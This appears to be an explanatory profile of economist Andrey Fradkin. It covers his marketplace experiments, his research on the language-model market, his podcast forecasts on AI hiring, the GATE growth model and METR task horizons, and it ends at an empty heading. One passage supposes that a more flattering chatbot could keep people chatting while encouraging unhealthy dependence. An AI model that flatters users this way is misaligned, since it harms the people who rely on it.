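# Andrey Fradkin on the Economics of AI and AGI Forecasts

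## Who is Andrey Fradkin, and how does he form his views on AI?

Andrey Fradkin is an economist who studies digital marketplaces and the economics of artificial intelligence. He is a tenured associate professor of marketing at Boston University's Questrom School of Business. He and Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman University, host the podcast *Justified Posteriors*, where they estimate how likely a claim about AI is to be true, read a paper on it, and then say how much the paper changed their views. He has given probabilities on the show for claims about subjects ranging from call centers to world economic growth, which makes his opinions easier to check than most. He has also written papers on the market for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

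Andrey Fradkin has a degree in economics and mathematics from Duke and a doctorate in economics from Stanford, according to Boston University's *Andrey Fradkin, PhD*. *Andrey Fradkin*, his entry in RePEc's index of economists, dates the doctorate to 2014. While at Stanford, he worked as a data scientist at Airbnb. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy before moving to Boston University. As of June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Andrey Fradkin*, he was on leave from the university and working on the economics of AI at Amazon, where he has been an employee since August 2025.

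His job at Amazon gives him a stake in the subject. Amazon sells access to language models through its cloud business and has invested heavily in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so it gains if companies buy a lot of AI. Not all of his published odds favor the industry, but his employment is still relevant when weighing them.

### Research on platforms

Most of his academic work is about search and matching, such as how travelers find rooms or workers find jobs, and the obstacles to doing so, which economists call frictions. The publications on Boston University's *Andrey Fradkin* page include experiments on an online job board and a study of unemployment insurance that used Google search data. Where he can, he runs field experiments, which change something for real users chosen at random and compare them with users who didn't get the change.

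One of these tested whether a marketplace should pay for reviews. New Airbnb listings start with no reviews, and satisfied guests are more likely to write one, so early information about a listing is scarce and skewed positive. Between April 2014 and May 2016, Airbnb emailed guests who had stayed at a listing without reviews and had not written one within about eight or nine days of checkout. For a random set of listings, the email offered a $25 coupon for a review; for the others, it was only a reminder. Fradkin and Holtz (2021), in *More Reviews May Not Help*, report that the coupon raised the review rate by 53% and that the resulting reviews were less positive, as theory would predict. Each extra review led to 9.1% more bookings over the next 120 days, but for fewer nights, so revenue did not measurably change. Complaints, later ratings and guests' later use of Airbnb also showed no sign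 that guests were better matched with listings.

Fradkin and Holtz attribute this result to how the marketplace worked. Most listings were about to get a review from another guest anyway, and the median wait for a first review differed by only six days between the two groups. Airbnb also showed no star rating until a listing had three ratings, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star, so one extra rating had little effect on what guests saw. They conclude that an additional review is worth little when others are on the way, and note that a policy reaching a different set of guests might do better.

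Researchers can't switch Airbnb off at random, so Fradkin used market data to study how its arrival affected hotels and travelers. In *The Welfare Effects of Peer Entry*, Farronato and Fradkin (2022) combined Airbnb's own records with hotel data from large US cities, estimated a model of how travelers choose and how hotels compete, and then simulated 2014 without Airbnb. In the ten cities they modeled, travelers would have lost $305 million in consumer surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay), or about $70 for each night booked on Airbnb. Hosts gained about $26 per night from Airbnb, while hotels lost 1.6% of their revenue.

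Private hosts adjust their supply to prices about three times as strongly as hotels do, so more of them rent out rooms when hotels fill up, as in New York or on New Year's Eve. Farronato and Fradkin estimate that 62% of Airbnb guests would not have booked a hotel instead, and 87% on the busiest nights. These estimates depend on the model being roughly right, and they don't include Airbnb's effects on neighborhoods and rents. The paper discloses that Fradkin, a former Airbnb employee, had held the company's stock.

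His study of Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, mixes both methods. For *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) built a browser extension that can remove products from Amazon's pages before the shopper sees them. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers through Facebook ads, and 1,579 completed the main shopping task. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one group and random products from a second, while a third group shopped as usual. Hiding random products made it possible to separate the effect of losing Amazon's brands from the effect of having fewer products to choose from.

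Shoppers who could not see Amazon's brands chose broadly similar products at similar prices, and did not search longer or switch to other retailers. A model fitted to their choices still implies that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus by 5.4%, mostly because some people like those brands a lot. Farronato, Fradkin and Mackay's earlier paper, *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, found that Amazon ranks its own brands above similar-looking products. But when Farronato and colleagues simulated moving Amazon's brands five places down the page, shoppers ended up 0.26% worse off.

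This finding is convenient for Amazon, where Fradkin now works. The paper discloses his job and says that he and his two coauthors finished the research before he joined Amazon and that their universities paid for it. They also registered their plan for the experimental comparisons in advance. However, the 5.4% figure comes from the model, which relies on an assumption about how sharply shoppers react to prices, and it covers only the short run.

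In each of these markets, a local detail such as a rounding rule or a sold-out hotel complicated a sensible general explanation. Fradkin is similarly suspicious of papers about AI, and he asks exactly what the treatment changed and how everyone else in the market will respond.

### *Justified Posteriors*

Fradkin and Benzell met at MIT about a decade ago, while Fradkin was hosting an earlier podcast. They launched their current podcast in late 2024, as Krass recounts in *Economics and AI Meet on 'Justified Posteriors' Podcast*, with an episode on "Situational Awareness", a long essay by the AI researcher and investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. The episode was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary.

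The podcast's title comes from Bayesian statistics. A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. In May 2025, Fradkin said in Marginal Revolution's *New AI and economics podcast* that the hosts state their priors, read a paper, discuss it, and update their beliefs. Boston University's *Justified Posteriors* page names the university's Digital Business Institute as sponsor, and Benzell and Fradkin have also run an episode sponsored by Revelio Labs, which sells labor market data. The podcast has an audience of a few thousand people.

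The show has moved away from its original format. Of the eleven episodes on Benzell and Fradkin's *Justified Posteriors* site from June through October 2026, eight were conversations with a guest, including one with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, and only two had the hosts alone discussing a paper. Hosts seldom have to commit to a number in an interview, so the paper episodes are a better record of Fradkin's own beliefs.

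Fradkin also learns about AI by using it. In an episode recorded in November 2025, in which he and Benzell discussed scientists' experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5, he said he used language models constantly, partly to find out what they could and could not do. He found them good at checking his mathematics and at repeating for a second country an analysis he had already designed for the first, but they could not yet take a research question from start to finish without his judgment.

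That description matches how economists usually think of a job, as a bundle of tasks. A machine can take over some tasks and leave the others, and the effect on the worker depends on how the tasks interact. Tasks are complements when each is worth more if the other is also done. For example, a faster analysis is worth more to a researcher who has a good question. If one task in a set of complements can't be sped up, it becomes a bottleneck for the whole set, however fast the others become.

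### A worked example: AI job interviews

An episode from early 2026 on Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025) illustrates the method. The paper reports a field experiment with a firm that recruits for call centers in the Philippines. The jobs pay $300 to $400 a month, and annual staff turnover is about 60%. The researchers randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The AI took over one of the recruiters' tasks, interviewing, but in every group human recruiters evaluated the interview alongside a standardized test and decided whom to hire.

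AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18%, and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had not forecast these results. The increases are relative. About one applicant in ten got an offer to begin with, so the gain is roughly one more offer per hundred applicants. The comparison was still large, with 53,660 applications assigned directly to either an AI or a human interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools.

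The experiment also revealed a small bottleneck in how recruiters reviewed interviews. The AI could interview applicants at any hour, while human interviews had to be scheduled, but applicants who spoke to the AI waited longer for a decision. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI sessions, eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports. Benzell suspected that recruiters disliked listening to them. Fradkin guessed that the firm's procedures put those reviews later in the queue, which a firm could fix.

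Before discussing the results, Fradkin put the chance that an AI would beat a human interviewer at 20% or less for call centers and about 1% for higher-end jobs. He reasoned in Benzell and Fradkin's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* that odd things happen in interviews, and that a firm learns to handle them only by running the process many times. Employers of professors or executives also still pay for several rounds of interviews and a dinner, which suggested to him that the extra rounds serve some purpose.

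He was impressed by the experiment, but his explanation of its results was fairly modest. The AI covered more of the planned topics and kept closer to the script, which should make hiring decisions less noisy. He thought the two interview methods mostly led to the same hires, with the AI adding a few marginal candidates whom a noisier interview would have missed. His main complaint was that applicants interviewed by the AI also got their interviews sooner and at times that suited them, so part of the effect may come from reaching people while they were still keen. Human recruiters made the offers, so the extra hiring also partly reflects how they used the information.

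Benzell and Fradkin also worried about outcomes that retention does not measure, Benzell especially about the rare disastrous hire. In a later version of the paper, which partly addresses this concern, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) find no decline in the productivity of the workers hired, though a few disastrous hires might not show up in an average.

Fradkin finished at 75% for call centers and 5% for interviews in general. Bayes' rule, which governs updates of this kind, works on odds:

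posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Moving from 20% to 75% raises the odds twelvefold, from 1:4 to 3:1. The smaller move from 1% to 5% still raises them about fivefold, from 1:99 to 1:19. Fradkin did not do this calculation on the show, but it suggests that he took the call-center result as real evidence about other jobs too, though he started from a very low probability.

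The factor of twelve is too high as a measure of how much his view changed, because his two estimates were for different questions. His 20% was only about match quality, or whether the AI would pick better people. His 75% was the chance that the technology, "if correctly implemented", would pay for itself. That is an easier test, since a slightly worse but far cheaper interviewer can pass it. The show notes present the two estimates as a single claim, "20% → 75%". Some of the change is surely real, given how surprised he was that the tool worked at all, but nobody can say how much.

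He thought call centers were nearly certain to adopt AI interviews within six months to a year. The 5% figure reflects a different obstacle, which is that firms would have to reorganize all of hiring before AI interviews became worthwhile more generally. He expected little to change until they did.

The hosts also estimated the probability of a broader outcome, that AI used by both employers and applicants would improve job matching over the next five to ten years. Fradkin's estimate was 55% both before and after the paper. Benzell's rose from 75% to 76%, and Fradkin asked him why he had moved at all. Fradkin had never doubted that an AI would be able to interview people by then, so he learned little about how the market would settle from evidence that one already could. Employers may be flooded with applications that take little effort to send, and AI interviews still take applicants' time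 even if they cost firms almost nothing.

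## What has his research found about the market for language models?

Fradkin's own research on AI also looks at how a market settles, in this case the market for language models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend enormous sums on training models, and they can earn the money back only if customers pay more than the models cost to run. Companies can charge that markup and still keep customers if their models differ in ways that buyers care about. Otherwise, buyers take the cheapest model and competition pushes prices down to cost.

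Economists say that products differ vertically when everyone agrees that one is better, and horizontally when buyers facing the same prices disagree about which is best. Better language models come out several times a year, so no company can expect to have the best one for long. Horizontal differences let a company that has fallen behind keep charging a markup to buyers who still prefer its model. Fradkin looks for evidence of horizontal differences partly in multihoming, the use of several competing products at once.

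### The OpenRouter study

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. OpenRouter publishes how many tokens (the word fragments that sellers use to measure text) each model handles per day. Fradkin collected these figures for 249 models from January 11 to April 11, 2025. Traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day over that period.

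He checks whether rival models lose traffic when a major model is released. This works only if nothing else big happened on OpenRouter at the same time, such as a popular app joining, and if the release itself didn't bring people to the platform or drive them away.

Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, is the clearest case. Developers adopted the model quickly, its usage settled within a few weeks, and traffic to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately. Fradkin saw no obvious change for GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Llama. In *One LLM to rule them all?*, a May 2025 episode of his podcast with Benzell, he put the cannibalization at roughly 80%, which would mean that about eight in ten of the new model's tokens came from its predecessor.

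Anthropic kept these customers even though Claude was neither the cheapest model nor the best on tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have qualities that benchmarks miss, a stronger brand, or a better fit with coding tools, but he can't distinguish between these explanations with his data.

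Fradkin concluded that two Google models, by contrast, expanded the market. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, soon handled more tokens than any of the models he compared it with, and none of them lost traffic when it was released. Gemini 2.5 Pro also became popular without an obvious loss of traffic for other models, though its first version was free and had usage limits.

This conclusion is less certain than the one about Claude. OpenRouter's traffic grew fivefold in three months, so a rival could lose customers to Gemini and still grow. Benzell pointed out on the podcast that new people were joining all the time, which makes switching hard to see without data on individual users. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the larger study that replaced this one, also found that total traffic rarely jumped above its trend when a major model came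 out. One would expect such jumps if these releases brought in a lot of new use.

Third, Fradkin found that apps commonly use several models. The coding assistants Cline and Roo Code, the two biggest apps in his data, both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most and Gemini 2.5 Pro next. SillyTavern, an app for chatting with fictional characters, relied mainly on DeepSeek and Claude.

Benzell doubted that this showed real differences in taste, because an app might keep an old model for users who depend on it, or send each request to whichever model is responding fastest. Fradkin replied that the models used by the same app were often both new, and agreed that he could test the point about speed.

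Benzell also said that AI experts had told him intelligence is one thing, which a model has more or less of, but Fradkin didn't believe it. He pointed to OpenAI's repeated changes to ChatGPT. A more flattering model might keep people chatting but also encourage an unhealthy dependence, and companies can settle such trade-offs differently. He did accept that the underlying models might be like balls of clay that differ only in size, and that the other differences might come from how somebody shapes them. If app developers do most of that shaping, they may also collect most of the markup.

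In the same episode, Fradkin gave "maybe 60/40" odds that the market would be more concentrated in two years, measured by revenue. Benzell said 85%. Fradkin expected a handful of models to compete closely and had "no doubt" that AI would be more competitive than search.

### What buyers paid in 2025

The larger study covers OpenRouter through early December 2025 and adds records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service that show how individual firms use models. Two of Fradkin's three coauthors work at Microsoft, which, like Amazon, sells access to models.

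The price of a given level of ability fell sharply, with a model as good as GPT-4 costing about a thousandth of what it had two years earlier. But Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens during 2025 because customers switched to better models. In January, the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index of benchmark results, and by the end of the year it came from one that scored 0.44.

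Makers of closed language models seem to have pricing power. Open-source models, which anyone can download and run, cost 87% less than closed models with similar scores. If models were commodities, the cheaper ones should win, but the open-source share of tokens rose only from about 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Makers of closed models also seldom changed their prices after launch. Some of the price gap may reflect quality that the scores don't measure, or worries about privacy and support.

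They could not count on keeping their customers, however. None of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 won a large share within a week of its launch in August, helped by subsidized prices and free access in Roo Code. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, kept growing at its earlier pace, so Anthropic could lose share of a growing market without visibly losing customers.

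Buyers also used different models for different jobs. Programmers used the most capable models on average, with a score of 0.51, compared with 0.32 for translation. Few buyers in any field used the best model available, which suggests that the extra ability was often not worth its price.

In the Azure records, the share of firms multihoming, or using more than one model in a month, rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of the multihoming firms still gave over 90% of their usage to one model, so Demirer and colleagues think they were mainly experimenting. This concentration weakens the case for multihoming that Fradkin had made from apps in April. But only OpenAI's models were widely used on Azure in those years, so firms there had little opportunity to divide their work between model makers.

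The study also estimates how strongly buyers respond to price. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so the study can compare prices while holding the model fixed. The preferred elasticity estimate is −1.11, meaning a host that cuts its price by 1% handles about 1.1% more tokens.

This number matters for the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. If prices follow costs, the paradox requires a price cut to raise total spending:

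spending = price × quantity

Spending rises after a price cut only if the elasticity is larger than one in size. At 1.11, a 10% cut would raise a host's revenue by just over 1%. Some of that gain comes from other hosts, so the whole market must respond less strongly. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that the paradox holds in the short run, though they say firms may find many more uses for cheap models over several years. The estimate is also uncertain enough that the true value could be below one, and part of the response comes from OpenRouter's software, which sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

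### How well the findings hold up

OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Nearly half of recent tokens in the 2025 data went to programming and about 15% to role-play, and many of the customers are young startups. In April 2025, customers were spending at a rate of about $73 million a year on the platform. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated that companies' spending on this kind of access rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of that year, so OpenRouter accounted for one or two percent at most. The data also leave out both direct use of ChatGPT and popular coding tools such as Cursor.

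People use OpenRouter because they want to be able to switch models, so its data probably overstate how much other customers switch. Fradkin accepted this on the podcast in May 2025. He said the study was not about ordinary ChatGPT users, who mostly stay with the model they are given, but he thought Cline and Roo Code users were fairly typical of people who program with AI. That seems reasonable for independent developers but less convincing for large companies, which often sign a contract with one provider.

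In 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version of *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, with the same main findings on prices and turnover. Selland (2026) provides newer data in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, which tracked OpenRouter for about six weeks from early August. About 80% of tokens went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models priced at $5 or more. This fits the 2025 finding that most work does not need the best model.

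Token counts understate the importance of expensive models, though. For every 100 million tokens at those shares, the cheap models would earn at most $80 at input prices and the expensive ones at least $16.50. The expensive models would therefore earn at least a fifth as much as the cheap ones from about one twenty-fourth as many tokens.

*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, presents a pricing model that predicts this kind of market split. In it, customers who gain little from AI move to cheap open-source models, those who gain a lot stay with premium ones, and the premium sellers cut prices for customers in between. The analyst Benedict Evans was more pessimistic about the sellers in *Ways to think about token pricing* in July 2026. He thought every trend he could see pointed toward model makers becoming low-margin infrastructure suppliers.

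Buyers keep paying very different prices for models with similar scores, so the evidence so far does not show that models are commodities. The evidence is weaker on whether the markups will last. Much may depend on the products that other companies build on top of the models. The journal article, quoted in *KI ist anders*, describes these products as still "in their infancy" outside a few industries. Fradkin had said in May 2025 that market concentration would depend on how closely a model maker has to work with each customer.

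### Diminishing returns and the Arena data

A maker's pricing power also depends on how much buyers value further improvement. Fradkin studied this in "Measuring Diminishing Returns to LLM Intelligence", a July 27, 2026 post on the *Justified Posteriors* site. The post uses preference data from Arena, a website where people compare models.

On Arena, a user enters a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their contests:

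1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the time. Gostev (2026) reports in *What Do Models Still Suck At?* that the data cover about 700 text models, going back to GPT-4. Because users don't know which model they are judging, brand should not affect their votes.

Votes are a limited measure of value because they record which answer somebody liked, but not what they would pay for it. If most requests are easy, two strong models may both answer them well, and votes will barely reflect improvements on hard ones. For benchmark indexes, Demirer and colleagues warn that one extra point may mean something different at 20 than at 60, so a curve that seems to flatten may partly reflect how the index is scaled.

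Researchers also dispute whether Arena's scores are fair. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers from Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere argued that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, which would inflate their scores by luck alone. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that Meta had already caused a scandal that spring, when people learned that the version of Llama 4 that topped the leaderboard was not the one it released.

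Arena replied that the claimed boost of over 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimated a boost of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of the time, so if Arena is right, private testing would do little damage to a study of broad trends. However, Arena has an interest in the answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue, and the major AI labs all use the leaderboard.

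Voters may also reward the wrong things, which is a harder problem for Fradkin's purpose. *What is lmarena actually measuring* raises the possibility that rising scores reflect persuasiveness more than intelligence. Willison noted in spring 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his usual model, ranked only 20th on Arena. Yet it handled the most input tokens on OpenRouter in Fradkin's first study. Votes on single answers evidently measure something different from choices about daily work, which are closer to what a seller can charge for.

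### AI agents that search and bargain

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), which Fradkin coauthored, discusses AI agents that can search for products, negotiate and apply for jobs on people's behalf. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained that firms exist because using markets is costly, since it involves work such as finding prices and writing contracts. Much of that cost is human labor, so cheap agents could change what firms do themselves and what they buy.

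Making transactions easier doesn't always make a market work better. When AI agents let people send job applications with almost no effort, each applicant gains by using one, even if the resulting flood of applications leaves everyone worse off. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits, so that sending an application or a message still signals real interest.

Who supplies the agent also matters. Customers could bring their own, which would compare offers across sites and follow their wishes more faithfully, or use one the platform provides. The authors call the second kind a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend out. A platform's agent works smoothly with its site, but it may steer customers toward what the platform wants to sell. The platform may also restrict outside agents, a choice that Amazon, Fradkin's employer, faces.

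Copying software costs almost nothing, so the authors expect agents to have less pricing power than human brokers, unless better results require a lot of computing. If extra quality soon stops mattering to users, agents may become free and be funded by advertising, as search engines are. It is less clear whether agents would also make other goods cheaper. Price differences between sellers persisted after the arrival of the internet, contrary to many economists' expectations, partly because sellers made their offers hard to compare.

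## Does he expect explosive growth or AGI soon?

Fradkin expects very capable AI well before he expects very fast economic growth. In late 2025 he thought it more likely than not that within five years AI would do a piece of research that takes an economist a month. Earlier that year, he gave about a one in a thousand chance that the world economy would grow by more than 20% in 2027. World output grows by around 3% in a normal year, and people in this debate often use "explosive growth" to mean rates of 30% or more.

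### The GATE model

The growth estimate comes from Justified Posteriors' *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a May 2025 episode about a model from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The model, GATE, joins forecasts of computing power to a fairly standard account of economic growth. It has three steps:

1. Investment in chips and research buys effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better hardware and better algorithms. Some of it goes to training new AI and the rest to running AI that already exists.
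2. Training compute determines what share of the economy's tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 100%, physical work included, at 10^36 operations in the default version. GPT-4's training took about 10^25.
3. AI workers join human workers in producing output, along with ordinary capital and a scarce input such as land or energy. Higher output then pays for more chips.

The model assumes that a single planner decides how much the whole world saves and invests. Its default settings gave a forecast of 23% world growth for 2027, which the hosts sometimes misquote as 27%. Benzell suggested odds of one in a thousand for growth that high, and Fradkin said his own were "somewhere in that range". After working through the paper, Fradkin thought he should raise his odds by "a tiny bit on a tiny bit".

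### Why he doubted the forecast

His main economic objection was that GATE does not deal carefully enough with how tasks fit together. He gave the podcast's transcripts as an example. Software now produces them almost unaided, which a model would count as one more automated task. But without the software, the hosts probably wouldn't have bothered with transcripts, so the gain is small.

GATE does treat tasks as complements, using a formula common in economics:

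total work = (average of *x*^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here *x* is the amount of human or AI labor on each task, and a more negative ρ means worse bottlenecks. Epoch's default is −0.65. At that value, suppose AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost while people stayed in their current jobs. Total work would rise to at most 1.7 times today's level with 30% of tasks automated and 2.9 times with 50%, but about 35 times with 90%.

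That fits Fradkin's intuition that productivity will rise most when AI can handle every step of a production process, so that nobody has to wait for a person. He added that some processes could reach that point long before the whole economy does. Complementarity is therefore a better argument for a slow start than for permanently slow growth. It doesn't rule out an early boom either, since a 1.7-fold rise equals three years of growth at 20%.

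His second reason was that much of the economy is slow to change because of constraints that have little to do with intelligence. Countries would still have to build housing and run clinical trials, factories would have to make robots, and patients might not want one to operate on them. Fradkin compared this to electric cars, which still haven't replaced the existing fleet. Benzell thought even these examples understated the problem. For the world to grow by 23% in a year, output would have to rise by about that much on average across all sectors, including mining by hand and low-paid cleaning.

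Third, Fradkin expected a delay while firms reorganize. He cited the productivity J-curve, an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a major new technology first put a lot of work into new processes and skills, and official statistics mostly don't count that work as investment. Measured productivity therefore looks poor at first and improves later. Fradkin thought this might already be happening with AI, and that the gains might show up in GDP in five or ten years.

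The J-curve is plausible but hard to test for now, because weak productivity figures in 2026 could mean either that firms are reorganizing or that AI is not very useful to them. However, his time range implies that the gains should be visible between about 2030 and 2035.

He also distrusted the model's inputs. One setting controls the range of compute over which automation happens, and he said that "no one has a clue" what it should be. When he lowered it from 55% to 40% on Epoch's website, the growth surge moved from 2027 to 2028. That delay is small, and the hosts' other complaint seems more damaging. They could not enter a future without a boom on the website. Even with the most pessimistic values it accepted, Benzell got 10% world growth in 2030.

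### What he conceded

Fradkin doubted the growth forecast much more than the technology. He thought there was a high chance that scaling alone, meaning more compute and data for existing methods, would produce very powerful AI. He accepted that GATE's range of compute would be enough for full automation, but asked how long it would take people to find the right algorithms. He called 20% growth physically possible, though he could picture it only in a "very knife-edge" scenario in which a superintelligent AI persuades everyone to do everything at once.

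He found the model too cautious in one respect. AI in GATE takes over existing work but doesn't invent better technology or make existing machines more efficient. Fradkin's example was a warehouse where AI decides when to run the heating and cooling, which makes the warehouse cheaper to run without taking over any worker's task. This omission could matter a great deal in the long run, because new technology is the usual source of lasting growth.

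He still valued GATE as a bridge between technologists and economists, since it made each side's assumptions clear enough to argue about.

### Between Acemoglu and Epoch

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is at the low end of the debate. He multiplies the share of work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch's June 2025 reply to skeptics, Potlogea and Ho put his estimate at less than 2% added to US GDP over ten years. GATE's default forecast for 2027 alone is more than ten times that.

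On the show, Benzell did a calculation like Acemoglu's. If a quarter of all work could be automated without new machinery, AI would have to take over practically all of that quarter by 2027 for growth to come close to 20%. The calculation is a good guide to the next year or two, but it is less useful further out because it leaves out the feedback loop in which higher output pays for more AI.

Potlogea and Ho agreed with the hosts about 2027, calling 23% growth "extremely unlikely". They defended GATE as a guide to what could happen eventually. In its default version, growth can pass 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when AI can do about 50% to 70% of them. They also added three obstacles: AI developers who can't capture all the value they create, uncertain investors, and workers who never change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, and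 became explosive around full automation.

This answers Fradkin's point about complements fairly well, but it doesn't address his stronger reasons. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology through the economy and the robots needed for manual work. GATE's automation percentages also describe what AI can do, whether or not firms have adopted it. If adoption takes ten years, growth could be far lower at the same level of capability.

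They consider it overconfident to put less than a 1% chance on growth ever passing 30% this century. Fradkin's one-in-a-thousand estimate was for a single year less than two years away, so it doesn't conflict with their view. He gave no odds for later dates, on which he might disagree with Acemoglu or Epoch.

The figures for 2026 look nothing like a takeoff. Jason Furman, a former White House economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom. These effects come from spending on AI, and Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Fradkin's forecast for 2027 looks likely to be right, but it was an easy one to make. Even Ege Erdil, one of GATE's authors, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers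 debate what we should do next*.

### AGI and month-long tasks

Fradkin doesn't appear to have given a date for AGI or a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. But he takes the possibility of AGI seriously enough that he lectured on it in a PhD course on business topics in spring 2025 and assigned two contrasting readings.

One was "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which extrapolates from the growth of effective compute to predict AGI by around 2027, followed by AI that improves itself. Fradkin wanted students to know what it feels like to work inside an AI company and expect enormous changes very soon. The other was a paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg on general purpose technologies, such as the steam engine. The benefits of these technologies come only as other industries invent uses for them. Neither the technology's inventors nor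 the people who invent uses for it can capture all the benefits of their work, so investment tends to be too low. Fradkin guessed that this underinvestment would outweigh any wasteful racing between AI labs.

Fradkin's closest thing to an AGI forecast is about long tasks, and it comes from *Are We There Yet?*, an episode of Justified Posteriors that he and Benzell recorded in late November 2025. They discussed a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to estimate each model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model succeeds at it half the time. The AI itself is usually much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued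 and carried over to real work, AI would within five years do many software tasks that take people a month.

For their month-long task, the hosts chose writing a solid second draft of an economics paper, given the data and the research question. The show notes give Fradkin's prior that AI will be able to do this as 50% within five years and near certainty within ten. But in the transcript, Benzell says "50/50", while Fradkin says only that five years is possible and that they are both "very bullish". After discussing the study, Benzell kept his five-year estimate at about 50% and lowered his ten-year one to 70% or 80%. Fradkin said he was more confident than Benzell about five years, which implies an estimate above 50%, though he didn't give a number. He also said he had barely changed his mind about ten years.

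The study wasn't what had moved him most. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.5, and he had used it the day before on work related to writing a paper. It did in about an hour what would have taken him a week, with expert but fairly minimal help from him. (The transcript attributes this remark to Benzell, but the conversation makes clear that it was Fradkin's.)

He considered METR's measure the most influential evaluation of AI progress in the world, but he thought a 50% success rate was of little practical interest and wanted to see 99%. He also objected that most of the tasks had a clear definition of success, while most of his own work was "super messy". He added that AI agents still had trouble with things people find easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed 888 hours and a lot of human help to finish a Pokémon game that children can play.

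How long a task takes also depends on how familiar the person is with the work. On problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a newcomer nearly five hours would take an insider between 16 minutes and an hour. Fradkin thought the insider was the better comparison for a company with its own programmers. But he also noted that METR gives models only basic tools, so people who set the models up carefully get better results than the benchmark suggests.

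METR has a good reason for not reporting the 99% figure he wanted. METR (2026) estimates that it would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would fail the test. According to a later note by METR (2026), the whole suite has about 230 tasks.

The trend since then has favored his forecast. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, a result discussed in AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein. Five more doublings would bring that to about 155 hours, close to a working month. At one doubling every seven months, that would happen in October 2028, two years before his five-year window ends. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, fits several trends. Three of them reach a month, on average, between November 2027 and September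 2028. A fourth levels off and almost never reaches a month, and the data aren't enough to determine which trend is right.

But even a month-long horizon wouldn't prove Fradkin right about economics papers. METR's tasks are self-contained, while people usually do month-long projects with others. His standard is also partly a matter of taste. He said an AI could already produce a third of a paper in a day, but not a whole paper he would like.

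### AI in science

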